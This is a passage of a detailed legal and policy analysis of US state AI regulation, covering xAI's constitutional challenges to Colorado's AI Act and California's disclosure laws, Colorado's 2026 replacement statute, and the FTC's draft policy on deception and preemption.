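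Grok is a harder case than the vendor's tool. People use it to answer questions about history and politics as well as to screen résumés, and new training data could change its answers in all of these uses. xAI's claim would be much stronger if it could show that it had no way to reduce the risk in hiring without changing Grok's general answers. But the act required only reasonable care, and a developer might have met that standard by documenting the model's weaknesses and forbidding customers to use it to rank applicants.

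The Supreme Court has not decided whether an AI model's output is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a company's protection might be weaker when it leaves judgments about content to AI. xAI also relies on users' right to receive information, which avoids this problem. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by mail, even though its authors had no First Amendment rights.

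xAI's other speech claim concerns the disclosures that developers owed to customers, the public and the attorney general. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to include factual and uncontroversial information in its advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to a state interest and not unduly burdensome. xAI replies that the act's disclosures were not advertising. It also argues that they were controversial, because a developer would have had to describe its work using Colorado's definition of discrimination.

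These objections apply to some disclosures more than others. A summary of training data or a list of a tool's limitations is ordinary product information, which the Denver employer would need before buying. A public statement on how a company manages "algorithmic discrimination" is closer to speech on a disputed political question. xAI pointed out that researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure fairness, and a developer would have had to choose among them.

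xAI also argues that Colorado did not need to compel these disclosures because many AI labs already publish tests for bias. That helps it show that the state had a less restrictive alternative, but it also suggests that the duty would not have been very burdensome.

### Interstate commerce after *National Pork Producers*

xAI says Colorado was regulating business in other states. The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, wherever farmers had raised them. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court refused to strike down the law merely because it affected how people did business in other states.

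However, the Court distinguished laws that directly control deals made elsewhere between people who have no tie to the state. xAI relies on that exception. The act protected any Colorado resident and did not specify where a decision had to be made. If a resident traveled to another state and visited a clinic that used Grok to make a medical decision, xAI could have been liable in Colorado, even though neither it nor the clinic had an office there.

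The exception fits xAI poorly, because the act covered only developers that did business in Colorado, and the company acknowledges that it has customers there. A court could also stop the act from applying to cases like the clinic and leave the rest in force. The act would then still cover a Denver employer deciding whom to interview for a Denver job, even if its software came from Texas.

xAI can cite *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), in which another federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on bullion dealers because it covered their sales to Minnesota residents anywhere in the world. That decision came before *National Pork Producers* and does not bind the Denver court, but it supports an objection to cases with no link to Colorado except a person's home address.

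xAI's separate argument about costs relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which forbids burdens on interstate commerce that are "clearly excessive" in relation to a law's local benefits. The company says it would have to change Grok nationwide and that Colorado's legislature made no findings that AI systems were causing discrimination. It adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, like xAI itself, have their headquarters in California.

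The last fact does not show that Colorado favored local companies, since a developer in Denver would have had the same duties. The rest of the argument resembles the pork producers' argument. Most of the justices kept the *Pike* test in that case, but the producers lost before trial despite the cost of changing their farms. Three justices thought judges could not sensibly weigh economic costs against moral benefits, and preventing discrimination is at least as hard to value in money as animal welfare.

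xAI also contradicts itself about the benefits. In its commerce claim, it says existing laws already prohibit discriminatory outcomes, so the act would add little. In its speech claim, it says those laws target intentional discrimination and the act went much further. A plaintiff may argue in the alternative, but the second description gives Colorado a benefit to put on its side of the balance.

### Vagueness

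A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts demand more precision when a law affects speech.

xAI objects to terms such as "reasonable care", "substantial factor", "credible report" and "historical discrimination". It argues, for example, that one consumer's complaint might count as a credible report and start the 90-day deadline for notifying the attorney general. It also objects that the attorney general could both write the rules and decide whom to sue.

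The challenge to "reasonable care" is weak because courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for generations. Many regulators both write and enforce rules, and here the rules could have answered some of xAI's questions before anyone faced a penalty. Courts also tolerate more uncertainty in civil laws than in criminal ones.

The definition of discrimination was a better target, because the act never explained what made an unequal impact "unlawful".

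Another of xAI's examples shows that the act was broad more than vague. If a judge used AI to make a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' law schools and grades, the spreadsheet might count as content that the judge used as a basis for hiring. The definition may have covered too much harmless work, but that alone would not make it vague.

### Equal protection

The Justice Department argues that the act both compelled and authorized discrimination. In its press release, the department (2026) objected that the act required AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

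Courts apply strict scrutiny when a state classifies people by race. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law does not face that test merely because it affects groups differently. The act did not tell companies to prefer anyone by race or sex, so the department has to show that companies could comply only by doing so.

It argues that a company facing liability for unequal results would adjust its software until the results were equal. When places are limited, helping one group then means rejecting members of another. Take the earlier example, in which the Denver employer's tool passed 48 of 80 men and 24 of 60 women, and suppose the employer has exactly 72 interview slots. It could reach the four-fifths ratio by interviewing 45 men and 27 women, since

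(27 ÷ 60) ÷ (45 ÷ 80) = 0.45 ÷ 0.5625 = 0.80.

Three men would lose their interviews. If the employer replaced them because of their sex, it would be discriminating against them.

Colorado could reply that the act did not require a particular ratio. The employer could instead have dropped an unjustified rule for everyone. Some men might still have lost interviews, but not because they were men. A company can also measure its results by group without treating individual applicants differently.

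In a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the department predicted that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". But the act never took effect, so there is no record of companies responding this way, and a court would have to decide largely on predictions whether the act compelled discrimination. That claim looks weak under current precedent, but it could succeed if the Supreme Court extended its 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions to laws on disparate impact.

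The diversity exemption is easier to attack. Colorado gave no justification for it in the act, and the Supreme Court has held that remedying discrimination in society at large is not a compelling reason to classify people by race. Colorado could answer that it only declined to prohibit the exempted conduct under this act, and that other discrimination laws still apply. That might not be enough, because in *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967) the Court struck down a California provision that encouraged private discrimination in housing.

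The exemption was narrower than the challengers suggest. xAI describes it as a safe harbor for developers that build AI to increase diversity, but it covered only systems whose "sole purpose" was to widen a pool of people, such as applicants. A general-purpose model such as Grok has many other purposes. A court could also have struck out the exemption and left every duty in the act standing, so winning on this point might have changed little for developers.

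Colorado's replacement law drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination, which removes the main target of the equal protection claims. The objections to compelled disclosure and to regulation of other states' commerce could survive in an amended complaint, because the replacement still requires notices and disclosures.

### California's training-data law

SB 53 does not regulate discrimination, so the equal protection arguments do not apply to it. Because it relies on disclosure, the most serious constitutional objection is compelled speech. The closest AI case is xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, that law requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the data sets they used.

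xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. Bernal also criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

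The decision is therefore a limited victory for California. A developer with specific evidence that a disclosure would reveal a valuable secret might do better.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state defended the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supported California. In its summary of the brief, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

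xAI asked the court on November 18 to reverse Bernal's decision, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not published a ruling by November 28, so California could still enforce the law against the company.

### What a ruling on climate disclosure suggests about SB 53

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that require large companies to disclose information about climate change. The same court would hear an appeal over SB 53, which, like the climate laws, requires companies to report on their own activities and risks.

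The Ninth Circuit allowed California to make companies report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The court treated these reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial state interest. It found that giving investors accurate data met that standard.

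The court applied strict scrutiny to two other requirements and found both likely unconstitutional. Companies would have had to report emissions by their suppliers and customers and publish reports on their own financial risks from climate change. In the court's view, the risk reports required companies to predict uncertain events and make value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject.

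These findings are preliminary. The trial court has not yet decided whether the laws are constitutional, and both sides can still request a rehearing before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). If the reasoning stands, courts applying it would probably treat SB 53's requirements differently from one another.

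| What SB 53 requires | Kind of information | Closest climate requirement | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident reports | Facts about a past event | A company's own emissions, allowed | Low |
| Release dates, intended uses and restrictions | Facts about a product | A company's own emissions, allowed | Low |
| Frontier framework | The company's own procedures, with some judgments about risk | Between the two | Moderate |
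| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Predictions about what a model could do | Climate-risk reports, blocked | Highest |

Suppose the California lab tests whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test result is a fact about the lab's product, but concluding that the model poses an acceptable risk is partly a prediction and partly a value judgment. A developer that considers such risks speculative could object that California is forcing it to discuss them as if they were real.

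Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 would help that developer. The court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. It also blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. Both laws, however, required companies to judge other people's speech, whereas SB 53's assessments concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

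California could also distinguish SB 53 from the climate-risk law. SB 53 lets developers choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards, and it does not punish reasonable, good-faith statements about risk. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger interest than informing investors. These differences would give the state a better case even under strict scrutiny, although it would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

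That requirement could be difficult to meet. The Ninth Circuit suggested that California could have encouraged voluntary climate disclosure or regulated emissions directly. Many labs already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so a challenger could make the same argument about SB 53. The industry would like direct regulation less. If a state could not make labs describe their tests, it might require them to run the tests or set limits on the models they release. Such rules would be easier to defend as regulation of conduct.

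A challenger might also win only in part. SB 53 has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the requirement to publish risk summaries and keep the requirement to report incidents. If a lab broke a promise in a framework it had published voluntarily, the attorney general could penalize the lab only if another law, such as the ban on deceptive business practices, covered the broken promise. Ninth Circuit rulings would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits.

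The other constitutional claims look weaker against the frontier-model laws than against Colorado's original act. A large developer that offers its model in California or New York has a clear connection to the state, and publishing the same framework in several states adds little cost. Most of the main thresholds are numerical, which makes the laws harder to challenge as vague.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. A company could still sue over the New York and Illinois laws before their first duties take effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a developer seeking a preliminary injunction now would have to explain why the matter had become urgent. In *xAI v. Ellison*, a case against Minnesota, the court refused an injunction, which shows that a company can lose emergency relief by suing late.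 The developer could still ask for a final ruling that SB 53 is unconstitutional, but it would probably have to comply while it waited.

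## May 2026: Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado's SB 26-189 drops the original act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when software has influenced an important decision about them. Governor Jared Polis signed it five months after President Trump criticized the original act by name in an executive order and five weeks after xAI sued over that act. But state leaders had promised a rewrite in June 2024, and business, labor and consumer groups had agreed on the main terms before the lawsuit.

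### How the replacement passed

Senator Robert Rodriguez, who wrote the original act, tried to amend it in the regular session of 2025 but killed his own bill when few of the groups involved supported it. In a special session that August, legislators announced a deal that lobbyists defeated within half a day, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). The main dispute was over joint and several liability, which would have let a rejected applicant collect all her damages from either the employer or the vendor.

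Polis convened a working group in October 2025. Its business and technology members often disagreed with those from labor and civil-rights groups, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). The group met in private and announced a unanimous proposal on March 17, 2026. The proposal settled the liability dispute by dividing responsibility according to fault. If a court awarded an applicant $100,000 and found the vendor 70% responsible, the vendor would ordinarily owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000.

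The bill reached the Senate on May 1. Rodriguez said it was "98%" the group's proposal, according to The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). He had privately tried to restore impact assessments, but start-ups and venture capitalists objected, and he gave up rather than break the agreement. The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2026) that everybody had both lost and won.

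### Why Colorado gave up the original act

Business opposition is the best-documented cause. According to Axios, Polis formed the working group because technology firms, investors and business leaders objected to the original act. Technology companies had warned that it would drive AI developers out of the state, and critics blamed the act when the software company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026, though one company's departure is weak evidence of a wider exodus.

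Polis's doubts about the original act predated the Trump administration. He supported the ten-year federal moratorium, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser opposed the moratorium but still wanted the act changed, so officials could support a rewrite without agreeing with Washington.

Elon Musk's lawsuit probably did not force the change, although a photo caption in El Comercio de Colorado, a local newspaper, said it did. His company xAI sued on April 9, more than three weeks after the group had published its proposal, and the legislature changed little of it afterward. The suit may have made legislators more eager to finish, but Colorado had already agreed to pause enforcement by the time the bill appeared.

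The influence of the executive order is harder to rule out, because Trump signed it while the group was negotiating. Members of the group who spoke to The Gazette and The Sum & Substance talked about liability, the right to fix violations and the balance between regulation and innovation, not about the order. This doesn't prove that the order had no influence, since Colorado Democrats had little reason to admit yielding to Trump. But the state had been trying to rewrite the act for 18 months before the order, and the June 30 start date would have forced a decision anyway. The federal campaign probably reinforced a decision Colorado was already making.

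### Which software the new act covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. Under the original act, an output only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering the outcome.

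The act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. Unlike the original act, it does not cover legal services. It also excludes most uses of software to prevent fraud, and tools that an individual uses solely to summarize, translate or organize information for human review.

General-purpose chatbots are outside the act if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. This addresses one of xAI's main complaints, that Grok was "high-risk" merely because a customer could use it to screen résumés. xAI could now avoid the developer's duties largely by controlling how it markets Grok and what its terms of use forbid.

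Developers of covered ADMT must give deployers a description of its intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also notify deployers of material updates. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years.

### One rejected applicant under both acts

Suppose a Denver woman applies for a job with the Denver employer in January 2027. The Texas vendor's tool misreads the dates on her résumé, records a false two-year employment gap, and ranks her 90th of 140 applicants. A manager interviews the top 72 and rejects her on February 1.

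| Stage | Original act, had it taken effect | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The employer runs a risk program, assesses the tool's impact every year and tells her about the tool | The employer tells her about the tool, or posts a prominent notice where she applies |
| At the decision | The employer uses reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | The act adds no duty of care; general discrimination law applies |
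| After the rejection | The employer gives the principal reasons, the tool's contribution and the data it used | By March 3, the employer describes the decision and the tool's role, and explains her rights |
| If she objects | She can correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible | She can correct wrong data and get human review where commercially reasonable |
| Afterward | The employer reports any algorithmic discrimination it discovers to the attorney general within 90 days | The employer keeps its records until at least February 1, 2030 |

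The new act does not require the employer to give her the principal reasons for the rejection. She would learn that the tool had ranked her, and could ask for its name, its developer and the types and sources of data it used. She would then have to request the data itself to find the mistake. She could correct the dates but would have no right to correct the ranking, because the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores from correction.

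Human review could solve that problem, because the reviewer must consider the primary evidence, and someone who read her résumé would see that the gap did not exist. The reviewer must also have training and the authority to override the decision, and may not simply default to the tool's output. The reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the ranking, even though the applicant need not receive them.

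However, the act requires the employer to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company that rejects thousands of people could argue that reviewing every request would cost too much. It also does not require the employer to keep the job open in the meantime.

### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. SB 26-189 sets no penalty of its own, so the Consumer Protection Act's penalties apply. That statute also set the penalties under the original AI Act, at up to $20,000 per violation.

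Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated, or cannot be fixed. Rodriguez insisted on the expiry date and called the provision "not an eternal get-out-of-jail-free card", according to KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026). Bryan Leach, chief executive of the shopping app Ibotta, wanted the provision to be permanent because a company might not know it was breaking the law.

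Enforcement may be light at first. The act gives the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it will need less than half of one additional full-time employee. The court-approved pause in xAI's lawsuit also covers the replacement law, so even a company that ignores the act from January 1 might not face penalties for months.

### The unfinished rules

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027, the day the act takes effect. Weiser's office published a first draft on August 11 and an interim draft on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. As of early December, it does not appear to have adopted final rules.

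The most disputed provision concerns when a tool materially influences a decision. Under the interim draft, the state would presume influence if the tool's output was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the result. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this treats agreement as causation. A manager who read the woman's résumé, saw her ranking but ignored it, and rejected her for lack of experience would still trigger the presumption.

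The Chamber is right that the statute requires an effect on the outcome. But the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence that the manager reviewed her application independently. Only the employer is likely to have that evidence, which is a good reason to make the employer produce it.

The draft would give the applicant more information than the statute clearly requires. She could get her ranking on request, and the employer would have to name its data sources. The Chamber wants employers to disclose only the categories of data and of sources. It argues that disclosing the scores could reveal how a proprietary model works and that large companies cannot trace every source.

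Business groups also want more time. Weiser's office has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but the Chamber asked for at least 12 months after the final rules because that offer does not bind the office. Weiser is term-limited and due to leave office in January. EPIC considers the draft a step forward but told the October hearing that many of its provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

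### Whether notice is enough

EPIC criticizes the legislature for removing the duty of care and the requirements for risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It also objects that individuals cannot sue under the act and that many likely users of the technology are exempt. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most health-care providers in the state owe patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies, except in decisions about employment or financial assistance.

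Supporters reply that the new act gives information to people who can use it. Representative Jennifer Bacon, a Democratic sponsor, argued that developers should explain their systems to the companies using them rather than to the attorney general, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce both supported the bill as a way to hold companies responsible without driving the industry away. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the Miami Herald that Colorado was going from a walk back to a crawl, but was "still moving forward".

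General anti-discrimination law still applies in full. Under the new act, neither using ADMT nor complying with the act is a defense to a discrimination claim, whereas the original act presumed that a company following its requirements had used reasonable care. The new act also specifies that a developer may be liable under state anti-discrimination laws if a deployer used the developer's product as intended. Unions welcomed this as a way to hold developers accountable. The act creates no new right to sue, however, so courts will have to decide how far existing laws apply to a vendor that never employed the applicant.

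EPIC has the stronger argument on prevention. In the earlier example, the tool passed 60% of men and 40% of women. The rejected woman would learn her own ranking but not those rates, which the act doesn't require anyone to calculate. Notice gives her a reason to ask questions, but she would probably have to sue under another law to find out whether the tool had treated women as a group unfairly. An impact assessment could have revealed the gap before she applied.

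### Which objections still apply

SB 26-189 removes whatever basis there was for the objection that Colorado makes AI models give false answers. The law does not regulate results, so a vendor can comply without changing any scores. It also omits the diversity exemption that the Justice Department attacked. The notices it requires for applicants could still be challenged as compelled speech, but they consist mostly of facts about a product and a decision, the kind of disclosure that courts accept most readily.

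The new law is still vague, though less so than the one it replaces. It drops the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "reasonable care", but companies must now interpret "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable", and they may receive the final rules only days before they have to comply.

Small companies have lost their partial exemption. The new act applies to organizations of every size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Most small deployers will still have less to do than under the original act, because the expensive duties they were exempt from no longer exist for anyone.

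The complaint about a patchwork of state rules also still applies. California's rules, which take effect the same day, cover fewer tools but require a more detailed notice in advance and often a way to opt out. An employer can comply with both states' rules but must work out which tools each state covers. Conflicts with federal law are less likely, because a lender can use its federal credit notice if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements, and Colorado doesn't require anyone to disclose what federal law forbids.

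The new act may be more vulnerable than the old one to a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. It protects job applicants who live in Colorado but does not require the job to be there, so a national employer that does business in the state might owe a notice to a Denver resident applying for a job in Ohio. The health-care exemption is more vulnerable, because it covers providers only if they operate from a location within Colorado. A telehealth company in Texas would have duties to Colorado patients that a Denver hospital using the same software would not. The Colorado Hospital Association told The Gazette that it supported extra safeguards where no Colorado-based provider oversees the AI tool. A court could see this difference in treatment as patient protection or as favoritism toward local hospitals, which the clause most clearly forbids.

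## July 2026: the FTC's claim that complying with state law can deceive consumers

On July 1, 2026, seven weeks after Colorado replaced its AI Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law might override the new law. It reasoned that users expect accurate answers from AI systems, so a developer may deceive them by altering those answers to satisfy a state law without telling them. A state law that required this would conflict with the federal ban on deception. The argument has two serious weaknesses. A developer can usually avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing what it changed, and a change that reduces discrimination can also make a tool more accurate.

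### The commission's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The commission wrote its nine-page draft in response to Executive Order 14365 and approved it 2–0.

The commission begins its draft with developers' advertising, citing Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" (PPC Land, 2026). It infers from such language that developers promise to aim for the best output they can produce. Under the draft, a developer would break that promise if it secretly trained a model to correct what the developer considered "historical injustices" in the facts. Hallucinations, which are false answers that result from a model's technical limits, would not count as deception.

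The commission applied this reasoning to Colorado. It argued that the state's law against algorithmic discrimination could push developers to distort accurate outputs, because they might be liable for uneven results across groups. It conceded that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but its announcement (FTC, 2026) describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

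The FTC's claim does not directly apply to the frontier-model laws. Those laws do not require developers to change a model's answers, and the commission exempted limits that developers impose for cybersecurity.

### Whether users would be deceived

The FTC has used the same test for deception since the 1980s. It must show that a company's representation, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The commission need not prove that anyone was actually deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in its comment on the draft. A company's motive doesn't matter either, so a developer could not excuse a false claim by pointing to a state law.

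If the Texas vendor advertises that its tool ranks applicants only by predicted job performance but secretly adds points to women's scores, it has probably deceived the Denver employer. The claim is explicit and false, and it concerns the main reason for buying the tool. The employer might also violate Title VII by using the adjusted scores.

The commission's theory covers much more than explicit claims like this one. The most detailed criticism comes from Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy office from 2018 to 2021. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he accepts that undisclosed goals can deceive consumers but argues that the commission assumed each element of the test instead of proving it.

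**Representation.** When an advertisement does not clearly imply a claim, the commission needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers think the advertisement makes that claim. The draft instead attributes one implied promise to a whole industry. Sayyed considers slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" puffery, exaggeration that ordinary people do not take as fact. "Accurate" is more specific, and a company that publishes an accuracy figure has made a claim others can check. But ACT, a trade group for app companies, said "best output" has no fixed meaning, and contrasted a creative-writing tool with an assistant designed for children.

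**Reasonable expectations.** The commission's main evidence is a figure that more than 90% of users do not fact-check AI outputs. Sayyed replied that this shows users rely on the answers but does not show what they believe about a developer's training goals. The commission acknowledged that AI systems usually pursue several goals at once and that consumers often expect this. Its evidence that developers secretly distort facts is also thin. Sayyed traced the central claim to a single news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

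Users may also expect a product to obey the law. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) made this argument in a comment joined by the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, including those of Colorado, California, New York and Illinois. The argument is especially persuasive for hiring software. An employer that could be sued for discrimination is unlikely to be surprised that its vendor tried to prevent it, although it might not expect the method the vendor used.

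The commission has a stronger case on materiality, at least for hiring tools. An employer would want to know whether a tool ranked applicants by predicted job performance or by something else, and claims about a product's performance are usually presumed material. The commission would have more to prove about a chatbot's answer to a disputed historical question.

The commission also treats similar design choices differently. Its examples of deception involve goals such as equity, but it exempts some safety refusals without asking whether users expect them, even though these refusals also deny users what they asked for. Sayyed recommended applying the same rule to every undisclosed goal, whatever its politics.

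### Why disclosure removes the conflict

The FTC's own account of deception gives developers a way to comply with both state and federal law. According to Reed Smith (2026), developers can shape what consumers expect by clearly and repeatedly disclosing that their systems put certain goals ahead of users' requests. A line hidden in the terms of service would not be enough, and the disclosure must be more prominent the further a system departs from what users expect.

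Suppose the vendor finds that its tool marks down every applicant with a two-year employment gap, which screens out far more women than men and does not predict job performance. The vendor drops the rule and, on the page that displays each ranking, tells the employer that the tool ignores employment gaps and why. The employer knows how the ranking works, so the vendor has not deceived it, and no state law discussed so far forbids the explanation. Colorado's replacement act even requires developers to describe their tools' limitations and notify deployers of material updates.

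An impossibility argument, which would claim that the vendor cannot obey both state law and the FTC Act, fails because the vendor writes its own advertising and notices, unlike the generic drug manufacturers in the Supreme Court's labeling cases. ICLE, a research center that applies economics to law, told the commission it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey both.

The commission could argue instead that state law is an obstacle to the federal purpose of accurate information, but disclosure serves that purpose. Disclosure may be expensive, or reduce sales if buyers dislike what they read, but Sayyed argued that this burden does not create obstacle preemption. He thought the commission should have said only that complying with state law does not excuse a deceptive claim.

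A real conflict would arise if a state required a developer to alter its outputs and either keep the alteration secret or describe the results as unaltered, because the state would then be requiring deception.

Required disclosures can also raise a First Amendment problem. A factual notice that a tool ignores employment gaps would probably be lawful, but the commission would run into the problem if it made the vendor describe its own design as putting "ideology" ahead of accuracy, because *Zauderer* covers only factual and uncontroversial information. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, went further in a joint comment with two other organizations, arguing that the policy would make the commission an arbiter of which outputs are accurate enough and that the disclaimers would make the constitutional problem worse.

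In its suit against Colorado, xAI claimed that training a model is a form of expression. This First Amendment argument is awkward for the administration's allies because, if a court accepted it, the FTC would also have less freedom to police the goals for which developers train their models. The FTC could still punish false factual claims about those models.

### The Colorado law had already changed

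Much of the commission's argument applies to a statute that Colorado had repealed on May 14. The commission used the original act as an example of states "requiring American companies to embed ideological bias", according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). In a footnote, the commission acknowledged that Colorado had "materially revised" the law but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

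According to Arnold & Porter, the commission's remaining objection is that the replacement's provision on developers' liability under existing anti-discrimination law pressures developers to alter outputs.

That objection is too broad, because it would also apply to federal law. Title VII covers disparate impact too, and employers want tools that will not expose them to lawsuits, so federal law creates the same pressure. If a vendor deceives its customers by quietly changing a tool to satisfy Colorado's discrimination law, it deceives them equally by quietly making the same change to satisfy Title VII. In both cases, the deception comes from failing to disclose the change. Congress also chose to preserve state discrimination laws when it wrote Title VII, and a general ban on deception is weak evidence that Congress meant to displace them.

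Illinois would be a more natural target than Colorado because its law explicitly covers AI that "has the effect" of discriminating. But that law binds employers, who rarely advertise the accuracy of their hiring software to applicants and, when they correct a tool they use themselves, have no customer for it who could be deceived.

### Whether preventing discrimination makes a tool less accurate

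The commission's factual premise is that a duty to prevent unequal results makes AI less accurate. Whether it does depends on why the results are unequal. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to an employer that can interview everyone its AI tool selects. The tool makes an error when it rejects a qualified person or selects an unqualified one.

| | Case 1: qualifications differ | Case 2: the tool uses a faulty proxy |
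|---|---|---|
| Qualified in the first and second groups | 60 and 40 | 60 and 60 |
| Tool selects | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Errors among 200 applicants | 0 | 20 |
| Selected after the change | 50 and 50 | 60 and 60 |
| Errors after the change | 20 | 0 |

In the first case, the tool is perfect. To select 50 people from each group, it must reject 10 qualified people from the first and accept 10 unqualified people from the second, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%. Even meeting the four-fifths ratio with the same number of interviews would mean selecting 55 and 45, which creates 10 errors. The commission has this situation in mind, and its arithmetic is correct.

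In the second case, both groups are equally qualified, but the tool rejects 20 qualified people in the second group because it relies on a poor proxy for ability, such as an unbroken work history. Replacing the proxy raises accuracy from 90% to 100% and removes the gap. If the employer could interview only 100 people, the corrected tool could choose 50 from each group, all of them qualified.

The original selection rates are the same in both cases, with a ratio of 0.67. An employer could not determine which case it was in from a New York City bias audit, which measures only those rates. It would need to know who was qualified, which is difficult because it sees later performance only for the people it hired. Managers' ratings of those people may also be biased.

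Health care provides a well-known example of a faulty proxy. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that selected patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their treatment, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

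Other research has found a trade-off. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) examined risk scores for criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that imposing common definitions of racial fairness would reduce public safety, because judges would have to release some higher-risk defendants and detain some lower-risk ones. By contrast, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2021) describes projects on subjects such as education, mental health and housing safety that reduced disparities with almost no loss of accuracy. The size of the trade-off therefore has to be measured for each tool.

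The state attorneys general cited a more recent example, a July 2026 New York Times report on genetic risk scores. Developers had trained the scores on large but racially homogeneous data, and the scores were less accurate for nonwhite patients. The FTC itself once emphasized this kind of problem, warning with other agencies in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that unrepresentative or error-filled data could skew automated systems and lead to unlawful discrimination.

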